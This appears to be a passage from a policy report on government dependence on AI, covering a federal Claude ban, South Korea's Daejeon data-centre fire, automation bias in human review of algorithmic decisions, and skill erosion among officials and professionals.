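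The civilian cases suggest that lock-in depends on how far an office has built its work around a tool. The Treasury's engineers used Claude as a programming assistant, one of several on the market, and replaced it easily. The State Department had designed StateChat to run on more than one model, and a source there told FedScoop that the ban had vindicated that decision. NASA had one pilot chatbot running on Claude and another planned. Neither had an obvious alternative, but hardly anyone could have depended on them yet.

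We can learn much less from the removal about whether any of this work could have continued without AI, because another model replaced Claude almost everywhere. A ban on all language models would have tested this directly, but no government has tried one.

In one small exception, a Pentagon official told Reuters that staff were in some cases using Microsoft Excel to search large sets of data by hand, a job they had given to Claude. So at least some staff could still do that task. But the official didn't say how many people did this, how much slower they were, or whether they made more mistakes. It is also a fairly easy case, because many analysts search tables for other purposes and so stay in practice.

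Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day in the Iran war, and that AI was doing analysis that used to take people days. If his figure is about right, analysts without any AI could hardly have kept up. The result would have differed from the backlog in a benefits office, because commanders can choose to strike fewer targets, while claims keep arriving even when no one is free to read them. The greater danger is that commanders would try to keep the same pace with less analysis behind each decision.

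### The fire in Daejeon

Michael said he feared a much more sudden loss. In Ma's *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (2026), he describes asking what would happen if Claude went down or refused a request during an operation with people at risk. The Pentagon never faced this, because it kept the old system running while it prepared the new ones.

South Korea's government lost hundreds of systems on the evening of 26 September 2025, when a lithium-ion battery caught fire at its data centre in Daejeon. These were ordinary digital systems, not AI. The fire destroyed 96 of them, and operators shut down the others at the site to protect them from the heat. The government first counted 647 systems out of action and later corrected this to 709. It had trouble counting partly because the software that held the inventory had also gone down.

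People could not use the mobile version of their identity card or Government24, the main website for certificates and applications. The post office's banking service stopped for about two days. Emergency call centres could still take voice calls but lost some of their other ways of receiving reports and locating callers.

Officials fell back on counters, telephones and paper. They sent applicants to local community centres, extended deadlines for taxes and other filings, and told bereaved families to book directly with crematoria because the national booking system was down. These arrangements kept some services going because South Korea still had staffed local offices. The arrangements worked better for receiving applications than for deciding them, since a clerk can accept a handwritten form but can't check it against a register that is offline.

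Recovery took about three months. Roughly a fifth of the systems were running again after ten days and more than half within four weeks. Nearly all were back by mid-November, and engineers restored the last of them around the end of December. They worked on the most important services first, so the worst disruption to the public was much shorter than the full recovery.

Some of the loss was permanent. The site held the only copy of G-Drive, an online store for officials' working documents, and the fire destroyed about 858 terabytes of data. The ministry responsible for civil service personnel was worst affected because it had told its staff to keep all their work there.

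### Failure with and without notice

There seems to be no well-documented case of a technical fault at an AI company stopping a public body's work. This is only weak evidence that such faults are harmless, because agencies rarely publish details of short interruptions, and until recently most of them used language models for drafting and searching, which can usually wait a few hours.

The nearest case is the switch-off of Claude at HHS, where staff learned by email on Monday 2 March that they could no longer log in from that day. For them, the political decision was much like a sudden outage, though they could still use ChatGPT or Gemini. At about the same time, the department's AI office emailed the technology chiefs of its divisions, telling them to start identifying which systems depended on Anthropic and what could replace them. An agency can do this work before a planned withdrawal,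 but HHS had to start after most of its staff had lost access.

A sudden AI failure would in some ways be milder than the Daejeon fire. Officials would still have their files, registers and telephones, and a company would probably restore a crashed model within hours. The failure would disrupt an office's work for an afternoon, but it would not leave the long backlog that several weeks without the system would.

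If an agency loses its AI for several weeks, the cause is most likely to be an event such as a legal ban, a security breach, a supplier's collapse, or the discovery that a system has been making wrong decisions for some time, rather than a technical fault. In the last case, the agency can't wait for the company to switch the model back on, and it may have to redo old decisions as well as make new ones. Another company's model would help only if experienced officials could confirm that it didn't share the fault, and the agency would also need those officials for everyday work.

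Advance notice solves much of this problem. With six months' notice, an office can run two systems side by side, compare their answers, retrain its staff and move its least important work first. It can also hire people, though slowly, as the IRS found. Without notice, it has only the staff, skills and instructions already in place. The Pentagon needed seven months to change models, which it would not have in a real emergency, so its experience is a poor guide to how it would cope with a sudden loss of AI.

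## Why officials stop checking what the AI tells them

Governments usually respond to worries about AI errors by promising human review, in which an official checks the system's output before or after it takes effect. A good reviewer reads the case, forms their own view, notices when the system's recommendation differs from it, and overturns the recommendation if it is wrong.

In a busy office, each step of checking a recommendation is easy to skip. The recommendation is often on the screen before the official opens the file, so it can influence how they read the case. They may have only a few minutes to review it. If they disagree with the recommendation, they may have to explain why in writing, but nobody asks them to explain agreeing. They rarely find out which of their decisions were wrong, because many people who are wrongly refused don't challenge the decision.

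*Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on how organisations use decision-support systems, reports that people who use these systems tend to hold the system responsible for the outcome. It adds that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and take in more information. An office that questions officials only when they depart from the AI's advice therefore makes them accountable for disagreeing, and gives them little reason to look closely at advice they accept.

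### How Polish job centres discouraged disagreement

From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The program added up points by fixed rules, so it was closer to Robodebt than to a language model, but counsellors had to accept or change its recommendations, as officials who review AI recommendations do. About a third of unemployed people were put in the third profile, which shut them out of most programmes, and they had no right of appeal.

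Counsellors changed only 0.58% of the computer's classifications, according to ministry figures reported in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had made a change at least once, so many of them knew how and were sometimes willing to. Only counsellors who wanted to change a classification had to type a justification and were shown a warning that the software recorded every change.

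Counsellors also had very little time. In 2014 each was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average. That December, the average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

Counsellors supplied much of what the program scored, so the figure of 0.58% doesn't prove that they trusted the computer blindly. The program took eight of its 24 answers from existing records, and the counsellor chose the other 16 from fixed lists. The list of obstacles to finding work left out homelessness, so a counsellor might tick "too much competition" for a homeless person, or make sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018), an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that many clerks treated the computer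 as the decision-maker, while others used it as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted the profile to suit the jobseeker. Counsellors who could choose the answers had no need to override the result. The written justifications and the log probably led them to exercise some of their judgement when choosing answers, where nobody could check it.

Even a conscientious counsellor would have struggled to say whether a profile was right. The ministry kept the scoring formula secret until a court ordered its release. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) found that the designers had tuned the formula to put 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, and later changed the target to 70% and 15% in each of the others. The actual shares were 2%, 65% and 33%, according to HIIG. Counsellors who asked whether a score reflected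 someone's chances of finding work were checking it for something its designers had not built it to measure.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias leads officials to trust the AI's advice too much, whoever the case concerns. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits their prejudices and discounting it when it doesn't. For example, a prejudiced official might accept a recommendation to refuse a claimant from a minority, but look for reasons to ignore the same recommendation about someone else. Officials can also reject correct advice, which is called algorithm aversion.

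Automation bias and selective adherence need different remedies. More time may help an official who accepts all the AI's advice, but not necessarily one who already weighs the advice and does so unfairly. Officials who adhere selectively can also override the AI often enough to seem careful, so managers would find the problem only by comparing overrides between groups of claimants.

An experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared the general public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials (143 of 1,592), and cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. The percentages appear to cover all trials, including those with correct advice, so the rates would be higher if only trials with incorrect advice were counted. The balance between the two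 errors also depends on how often the advice was correct. Cadets are a better stand-in for officials than the public is, but in the experiment they had no queue of claimants waiting.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and learned that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

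The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants and found neither pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials might become less alert as they forget it. The experiments are also limited as a test of automation bias because they compare an algorithm with an expert. They can show whether people defer more to the algorithm, but not whether they defer too much to both.

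*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research on London police officers who used live facial recognition and judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. It also cites studies of American courts in which judges were free to depart from defendants' risk scores. The judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same score, and their departures from the scores made racial disparities worse.

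*From satisficing to artificing*, Snow's study based on in-depth interviews with frontline officials, reached a more reassuring conclusion. Officials most often combined the tool's advice with their own judgement. Less often they ignored the tool, and they rarely deferred to it. However, interviews are a weak way to detect automation bias, because officials can't report errors they didn't notice.

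### Call screeners who caught the computer's mistakes

The best evidence that officials can correct a faulty system comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses government records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool scored a child's risk of being placed outside the home at 18 or higher, it flagged the case for investigation, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

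The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool some wrong data, often zeros in place of records, so screeners had seen some incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the screeners did, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool arrived.

The screeners took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but their choice of cases changed. Among reports that the correct calculation would have flagged, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

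The screeners were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners had recognised real need.

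The results for scores that were too high are weaker. Screeners investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged cases, so they were more sceptical of the wrong flags. Some of the wrongly flagged families may have needed a visit anyway, since the flag covered only one kind of risk. Outside the highest band of scores, screeners showed little sign of correcting overestimates.

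Screeners in Allegheny County dropped about a third of flagged cases, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so, while Polish counsellors changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. The tasks differed too much for an exact comparison. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest some likely reasons for the screeners' success. The screeners could hear the allegation and look up the original records, which gave them information unaffected by the tool's faulty calculation. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and it is not known whether recruits trained with it would do as well. The researchers could not test any of these explanations because they were studying past decisions.

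Language models may make it harder to keep these advantages. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that a system that makes suggestions might produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of text. An official can compare a score with the file, but may read an AI summary instead of the file. If the summary leaves out that a claimant's carer has died, nothing in the text looks wrong, and the official will find the omission only by reading the original documents, which takes up much of the time the summary saved. A Peruvian court clerk who spent ten minutes checking each of Amauta Pro's draft protection orders would become the slowest part of the process and an obvious target for managers who want to speed it up.

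### Why a more accurate system is harder to check

A hypothetical reviewer checks 30 AI decisions a day. If the system is wrong in one case out of 10, the reviewer gets about three errors a day and has good reason to stay alert. If it is wrong in one case out of 1,000, an error comes up about every 33 working days, and a reviewer who notices half of them will find one roughly every three months. In between, every check ends in agreement, so the reviewer comes to see checking as a waste of time.

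Rare errors cause trouble even for a reviewer who never gets bored. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of the system's errors but also overturns 2% of its correct decisions. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases.

| | System wrong 1 time in 10 | System wrong 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 1,000 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 800 | 8 |
| Correct decisions the reviewer overturns | 180 | 200 |
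| Errors after review | 380 | 202 |

With the less accurate system, review removes more than half of the errors. With the more accurate one, the same reviewer makes the results about 20 times worse, because 200 of the 208 overrides are mistakes. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f

where e is the system's error rate, h is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. For this reviewer, the break-even point is an error rate of 1 in 41.

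The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, but they are seldom equally bad. If the system wrongly stops a subsistence payment, the claimant may go hungry, while an official who wrongly restores a payment costs the state some money. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, this reviewer would still be worth having if each wrong refusal did at least 25 times as much harm as each wrong payment.

An average error rate can also hide a group for whom the system works badly. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 claimants are homeless and the system gets 5 of their cases wrong, along with 5 of the other 9,900. Its overall error rate is still 1 in 1,000, but for homeless claimants it is 1 in 20. Reviewing only the homeless claimants' cases would reduce those errors from 5 to about 3, while reviewing the other claimants' cases would add many more errors than it removed.

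A system's error rate can rise suddenly, as it did in Allegheny County when the data feed failed. Reviewers who have seen almost nothing but correct answers for a year are poorly prepared to notice. A low number of overrides could mean either that the system is accurate or that reviewers have stopped checking, so an office would have to plant known errors among the real cases to find out which.

### The case against relying on review

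Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 laws or bills, and concluded that most ask officials to do what people can't reliably do. Some documents restrict decisions made solely by a machine, but an agency can satisfy that rule by having an official approve everything. Others leave the final decision to an official's discretion, though people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. The most demanding documents call for "meaningful" oversight by an official who understands the system and considers all relevant information.

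The usual ways of making oversight meaningful have disappointing results. In studies that Green cites, explaining an algorithm's advice sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and showing people how a model worked made them worse at finding its errors. Automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output.

The second half of the argument is that a promise of human review can reassure politicians and the public that a flawed system is safe to use. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk-scoring tool called COMPAS in sentencing, despite concerns about its errors and biases, as long as they kept their discretion. When such a system does harm, the frontline official who approved its output can take the blame, despite having far less power than the leaders who chose the system.

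Green proposes an alternative called institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm in writing and produce evidence that any planned human review works. It could adopt the system only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification and evidence. Green doesn't propose removing the officials and letting the algorithms decide.

The screeners in Allegheny County did what Green says people can't do. Green mentions that study but treats it as an exception to a large body of contrary evidence. It may be more useful than that, because it suggests conditions under which review can work, such as access to the original records and experience of deciding without the tool. Few of the laboratory studies reproduce those conditions. The screeners' success is a reason to design review better, but hardly a reason to assume that any official who can override the tool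 will do as well.

Some overrides that look harmful may reflect a legitimate disagreement about aims. A risk score covers only part of what a judge or social worker has to consider, so overriding it isn't automatically a mistake. But this is a poor defence of judges who treat Black and white defendants with the same score differently, unless some other relevant fact explains the difference.

Review can also be valuable even when it doesn't reduce errors, because it gives the citizen someone who can hear new facts and is answerable for the result. Green accepts that decisions involving ethics and individual circumstances need human judgement. But for this to work, agencies have to give officials enough time to listen, and a five-minute interview with a hidden questionnaire is too short.

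The argument about responsibility seems the stronger half of Green's case, because it holds even if some officials review well. An agency that knows its system is often wrong should repair it or stop using it. Agencies can also find certain faults more easily than individual reviewers can. A caseworker who sees one wrong refusal every few months cannot tell that most wrong refusals concern homeless people, but an analyst with the whole office's records can find the pattern in an afternoon.

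Rare errors also create a problem for the existing rules. According to Green, British and European data-protection bodies warn that a decision may count as solely automated if officials agree with the algorithm too often. But if a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, an official who disagreed with it often enough to look independent would mostly be overturning correct decisions.

### When deferring to the machine is right

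An official should usually defer to an AI system when tests on similar cases have shown that it is more accurate than officials are, and when the official knows nothing about the case that the system doesn't. Overriding the system on a hunch would then mostly harm the people the official meant to help. This situation is not unusual, since statistical models have outperformed human experts on many prediction tasks for decades. Deference is easier to justify when a mistake is easy to reverse, as with the order in which an office opens its post.

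Officials have less reason to defer to an AI system when nobody has tested it on people like the claimant, when the system or its data has recently changed, or when the decision depends on a judgement of fairness instead of a prediction. They have the least reason to defer when they have information that the system lacks. If a caller tells a child welfare screener that a violent parent moved back into the home last night, and the county's records still show that parent living elsewhere, the screener should act on the call, no matter how accurate the system's past scores have been.

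## How officials lose skills, and why new ones may never gain them

The call screeners in Allegheny County had learned to judge reports of child abuse before they had a risk score to help them. An office can lose that kind of skill in two ways. Experienced officials get worse at a task when they stop doing it, and recruits never learn it if AI has taken over the routine work their predecessors trained on. A study of experienced officials can measure only the first kind of loss.

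In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people the hardest tasks, including stepping in when the machine fails, while taking away the practice they need to do those tasks well. Frimpong (2026) summarises her point in *AI Debris*, writing that people who no longer do routine work may be badly prepared to intervene.

Suppose software decides every straightforward claim for housing support and passes only disputed ones to officials. Experienced officials still get plenty of practice with disputes, perhaps more than before, which is a fair objection to Bainbridge. But they see fewer of the ordinary claims that help them recognise an unusual one, and they would be slow to decide ordinary claims if the software stopped working. New officials handle disputes from their first day, without having decided a few hundred straightforward claims under supervision.

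The recruits matter more as time passes. The office in the earlier example has 60 officials and 1,000 new cases a day, and each official could once handle 10 cases a day without the AI. If all 60 are veterans who keep 90% of their skill, they can handle 54% of new cases unaided. If six veterans then leave each year, and their replacements can work at only half the old rate without the AI, that share falls to 42% after five years and 30% after ten, when no veterans are left, even though the office still has 60 officials. The rates are invented, but normal staff turnover would push any office in this direction if its recruits had less unaided skill than the veterans they replaced.

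### Polish doctors on days without AI

One of the few direct measurements of whether experienced people lose skills comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a tool in late 2021 but used it only on certain dates, so their doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

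Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or cancer in 28.4% of patients. After it arrived, the rate was 22.4% when they worked without it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

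With the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3%. This was higher than the unaided rate in the same months but lower than the rate before the tool was introduced, although the second difference could be due to chance. Anyone who compared only AI days with non-AI days would credit the tool with a gain of 2.9 points, even though detection may have fallen overall. A government could make the same mistake if it tested an AI assistant by switching it off for staff who were already used to it.

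The AI may not have caused the fall. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first, because Poland had suspended its national screening programme, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. They also had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI.

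Much of the fall came from a few people. Among the five women, detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Detection fell most at the centres that started with the highest rates, as would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck. The doctors found no fewer advanced adenomas or cancers, so the study doesn't show that patients came to harm.

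Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors, who had practised for decades, would hardly change in three months. They were ruling out a general drift over time, but the same argument makes it unlikely that the AI caused the doctors to forget what they knew. If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors had probably come to expect help and looked less hard without it, which is close to the researchers' explanation. Effort can return much faster than skill, so a benefits office whose AI failed could struggle for a week if its staff were only making less effort, but for a year if they had lost their skills.

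A longer study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline. According to the October 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, it covered more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies at one centre over three years. Doctors who had already been finding adenomas in at least a quarter of their patients got better, even when they worked without AI. Doctors with lower detection rates neither improved nor declined. The research team included developers of the AI system, and the centre may be unusual. Even so, three years of follow-up makes lasting skill loss among practised doctors look less likely than the Polish result alone suggests.

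Neither study provides much evidence about newcomers. The editorial attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced doctors, but that study included only experienced ones. Okumura's team did not examine beginners separately.

### An accounting firm that removed its software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied people who had gone much longer without practice. An accounting firm in northern Europe used specialised software from 2008 to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The software calculated each asset's yearly loss in value, which the country's tax and accounting rules treat differently, and produced a finished tax report. In 2015 managers removed the software to simplify the firm's IT. The replacement had no such function, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

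Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two sets of figures, because the accountants hadn't realised that the software had been doing it. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's supplier to trace the errors and correct the reports.

The researchers worked out the causes from 25 interviews with 16 people. The software was so reliable that the accountants stopped following its calculations and sent its reports to the tax agency without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the agency asked questions, one accountant copied the software's suggested replies. The software could show how it reached its results, but the accountants rarely looked. Their managers saw good results and didn't make training compulsory. They relied on one designated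 expert to keep up with the rules, and that person left soon after the firm decided to drop the software.

Two of the accountants had joined the department at about the time the software arrived. They could handle standard cases, but they never learned the finer points that an older colleague had picked up by doing the work. While the software was running, managers did not notice this gap, or that veteran staff had forgotten what they once knew.

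This evidence comes from one firm, whose difficulties the researchers came across by chance during a broader study of automation. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before or after, and people's memories of what they once knew are unreliable. The software was a specialised accounting program, much narrower than a modern language model. But clients' accounts did contain errors, which are harder to dismiss than an interviewee's feeling of being rusty.

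### Learning with the answer to hand

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how people learn something new when AI can do it for them. Their study was part of a research fellowship at Anthropic, which sells AI programming tools. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required an unfamiliar code library, a set of ready-made functions for running several operations at once. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, while the rest had only instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

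The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15% of the available marks (the paper gives it as 17%). They weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person most needs when checking a machine's work. The programmers without AI made more mistakes during the tasks, typically three compared with one, and had to fix them unaided, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

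Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all their code finished fastest and averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts, and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better learners may have preferred to ask about concepts.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show what people would remember months later. Participants' jobs didn't depend on learning the library, and most had at least four years' experience, so they were new to the library but not to programming. A recruit to a benefits office has to learn what counts as evidence and when to doubt a claimant's account, which takes far longer than an hour with or without AI.

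*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports mixed results from other experiments. Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 people an AI assistant and later tested everyone under supervision without it. Those who had used the assistant did 0.27 standard deviations better, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. In a separate set of trials with 1,222 participants, people who had used AI did about 0.42 standard deviations worse afterwards, equivalent to dropping from the middle to about the 34th percentile.

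The conflict is smaller than it looks. In the first experiment, the gains went mainly to people who had asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once it was gone. In the other trials, the damage was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar split. Participants in all three comparisons chose how to use the assistant, so the results don't prove that telling recruits to ask for explanations would protect their learning. But the same pattern appeared in three separate pieces of research, so it probably would. A caseworker with 30 claims to clear by five o'clock, though, will be tempted to ask only for the decision.

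This evidence comes from doctors, accountants, programmers and volunteers in experiments. None of the research tested public officials, so applying it to caseworkers is a matter of judgement. Technical AI researchers have paid the subject little attention. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences and found none on the loss of skills, though such research is more likely to appear in medical or management journals.

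### Why switching the system off may not restore the skill

Frimpong argues that an office may not regain its old abilities after it removes the AI system that replaced them, although managers often assume it will. Frimpong calls this lasting loss of human expertise and judgement "capability debris". Skilled staff may have left, and much of what they knew was never written down. Those who remain may no longer trust their own decisions.

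Frimpong's two main cases don't demonstrate this. Amazon abandoned an AI hiring tool that marked down women's applications, but Frimpong acknowledges that no public evidence shows how the tool affected recruiters afterwards. The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal is evidence that families were harmed, but not that tax officials lost the ability to assess claims. Frimpong cites *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) for the idea that skills fail to return, but that paper appears to describe the same accounting firm as the later study. The argument is therefore plausible, but its main evidence comes from a single firm.

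That firm also shows that skills can recover. Managers made training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. The accountants worked through example cases together and studied old calculations to see how the software had reached its results. By mid-2017, about two years after the removal, their skills were clearly improving. "Debris" is a reasonable word for this kind of loss, which isn't permanent but lasts until somebody acts to reverse it.

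A benefits agency might find it harder to recover lost skills. The accountants could learn from the supplier's consultants, colleagues in other departments and chamber of commerce courses, because many other organisations do the same kind of accounting. Few employers other than the state decide disability claims. Welfare advisers and tribunal judges know the rules, but there are probably too few of them to restaff a national agency, and few have ever had to decide a dozen claims a day.

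### Skills that officials can afford to lose

Officials no longer need to do long division by hand, but some other skills still matter. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, offers a useful way to tell them apart. Some exercises only produce a result, and people can drop them when a machine produces it more cheaply. Others also teach judgement, such as what counts as evidence or when to doubt an answer. If AI takes over one of those, the results keep coming but fewer people learn to explain or challenge them. Yao gives the example of a caseworker who can't explain an eligibility decision. The argument is philosophical and doesn't measure how often this happens.

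Finland's social insurance institution, Kela, uses AI to sort the documents that people attach to benefit applications. According to the OECD's *Building an AI‑ready public workforce*, this saves caseworkers an estimated 38 years of full-time work every year. But recruits may have learned from sorting attachments what a convincing medical certificate looks like. If so, they now need to learn that some other way. Managers could find out by asking experienced caseworkers how they learned the job, ideally before introducing the system.

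The OECD calls fears that AI will worsen public-sector jobs or replace staff "currently speculative", and says that governments have so far adopted AI only to a limited extent. This fairly describes the evidence on jobs, but the OECD's brief doesn't assess skill loss, which would hardly have had time to appear if adoption is still limited. Until 2015, the accounting firm's managers would also have called the danger of skill loss speculative.

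Officials may also gain skills. The OECD expects problem-solving, critical thinking and social skills to become more important as AI takes over routine tasks, and a caseworker who spends less time on forms could become better at talking to people in distress. But the training the OECD describes is mostly about AI itself. France's national health insurance fund, for example, offers staff a one-hour online module on generative AI. Such courses can help staff use AI sensibly, but they won't teach a recruit to decide a claim without it.

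A more radical objection is that unaided skill hardly matters if the AI is always available and does the job better. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that AI raised detection rates among doctors of all skill levels in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health service. A patient whose doctor always has the tool has little reason to care how the doctor would do without it. The objection works best for a narrow tool whose results somebody can check later, as a laboratory can check tissue from a suspected growth. A benefits office rarely gets such a clear answer about whether it was right to refuse a claim.

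### What a study in a benefits office would measure

A decisive study would begin before officials started using AI. Researchers would give them past claims, including some unusual ones, for which an expert panel had already agreed the right decisions. The officials would decide the claims without AI, and the researchers would record their speed and accuracy, whether they noticed missing information, and whether they could explain their reasons. The researchers would repeat the test every six months for several years, using new claims of equal difficulty each time.

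The results would give s, the share of skill kept, in the formula for unaided capacity. Suppose an official once decided 10 claims a day and got 95% right, which is 9.5 correct decisions. Two years later, without the AI, the same official decides 8 a day and gets 90% right, which is 7.2 correct decisions, so s is about 76%.

The agency could separate the effect of AI from other changes in an office by introducing the system in some offices a year or two before others, in random order. The later offices would show what happens to skills without AI when caseloads rise or rules change, a comparison the Polish study lacked. Researchers would need roughly 680 test decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. In principle, 23 officials per group deciding 30 claims each would be enough. A real study would need several times as many officials, because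 one official's decisions tend to resemble each other and offices differ, but a national agency could easily provide them.

Recruits need a separate comparison because they have no earlier skill to lose. The agency could train some without AI for their first six months and others with it from the start, again assigned at random, and test both groups without AI after one year and after three. It would also need to record whether recruits asked the AI for explanations or for finished decisions. It could give some recruits a version that explains the rules but doesn't decide claims, to test whether the type of request itself affects their skill.

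Finally, the researchers would have some of the experienced officials work without AI for two months and test them every week. If their scores recovered within days, they had mostly been out of practice. If their scores were still low after two months, the office would have to retrain its staff or hire others before it could do without AI.

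## Who loses help when caseworkers and local offices disappear

A good caseworker decides claims and also helps people fix their applications and find other support. For example, a woman who has just lost her job might bring an application for housing support to a counter. The caseworker can notice that she has no proof of rent and tell her that a bank statement will do. If she has put her monthly pay in a box that asks for weekly pay, the caseworker can correct it. If she mentions that she looks after her father, the caseworker can tell her about a carer's benefit she had never heard of. An ordinary online form can require her to fill in every box, but it can't detect a believable figure that is wrong, and a menu of benefits helps only people who know what to look for.

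Small mistakes add up over a long application. Suppose a claim needs ten documents and entitled claimants get each one right 97% of the time. Only 74 claims in 100 would arrive complete, so an office that refuses every incomplete claim would turn away 26 entitled people in every 100. If a caseworker spotted and fixed four out of five mistakes, the office would turn away 6. Real applications can be longer than this. By 2008, people applying for welfare in British Columbia could need up to 30 forms, as Hicks reports in *The Effects of Field Office Closures on Social Assistance Take-Up and Targeting* (2025).

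A claimant who is refused can appeal, apply again or give up, but can't fix a problem that the refusal letter doesn't explain. People already receiving a benefit face the same risk whenever they have to prove they still qualify. According to Propel, a company that has tested AI agents on benefit applications, 17 million Americans lost Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, for procedural reasons during the eligibility checks that followed the pandemic. Some had probably stopped qualifying anyway.

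Officials can also discourage people from making claims. Hicks notes that staff in British Columbia could do this by repeatedly asking applicants whether they wished to continue.

### Indiana replaces its caseworkers

Two natural experiments in the United States show what happens when people lose this help. In each, a government changed its service in some places before others. Neither involved modern AI.

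In 2006 the governor of Indiana, Mitch Daniels, set out to modernise a welfare system that he said suffered from fraud, errors and very poor service. The state gave IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion to process applications for food assistance (SNAP), cash support for poor families with children (TANF) and Medicaid. About 1,500 of the state agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres, and claimants could now apply online or by telephone without meeting anyone. State officials still ultimately decided who qualified.

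Each family in the old system had a caseworker who met them face to face and guided them through the whole application. Under the new one, as Wu and Meyer describe in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023), software put tasks in a queue, and claimants spoke to a different operator each time they called. A single missing document could get an application refused, and refusal notices didn't identify the mistake. The number of unprocessed or lost documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. The state's later lawsuit against IBM describes a woman with terminal cancer who missed a renewal interview because she was in hospital. She lost her benefits even though she rang the call centre to explain.

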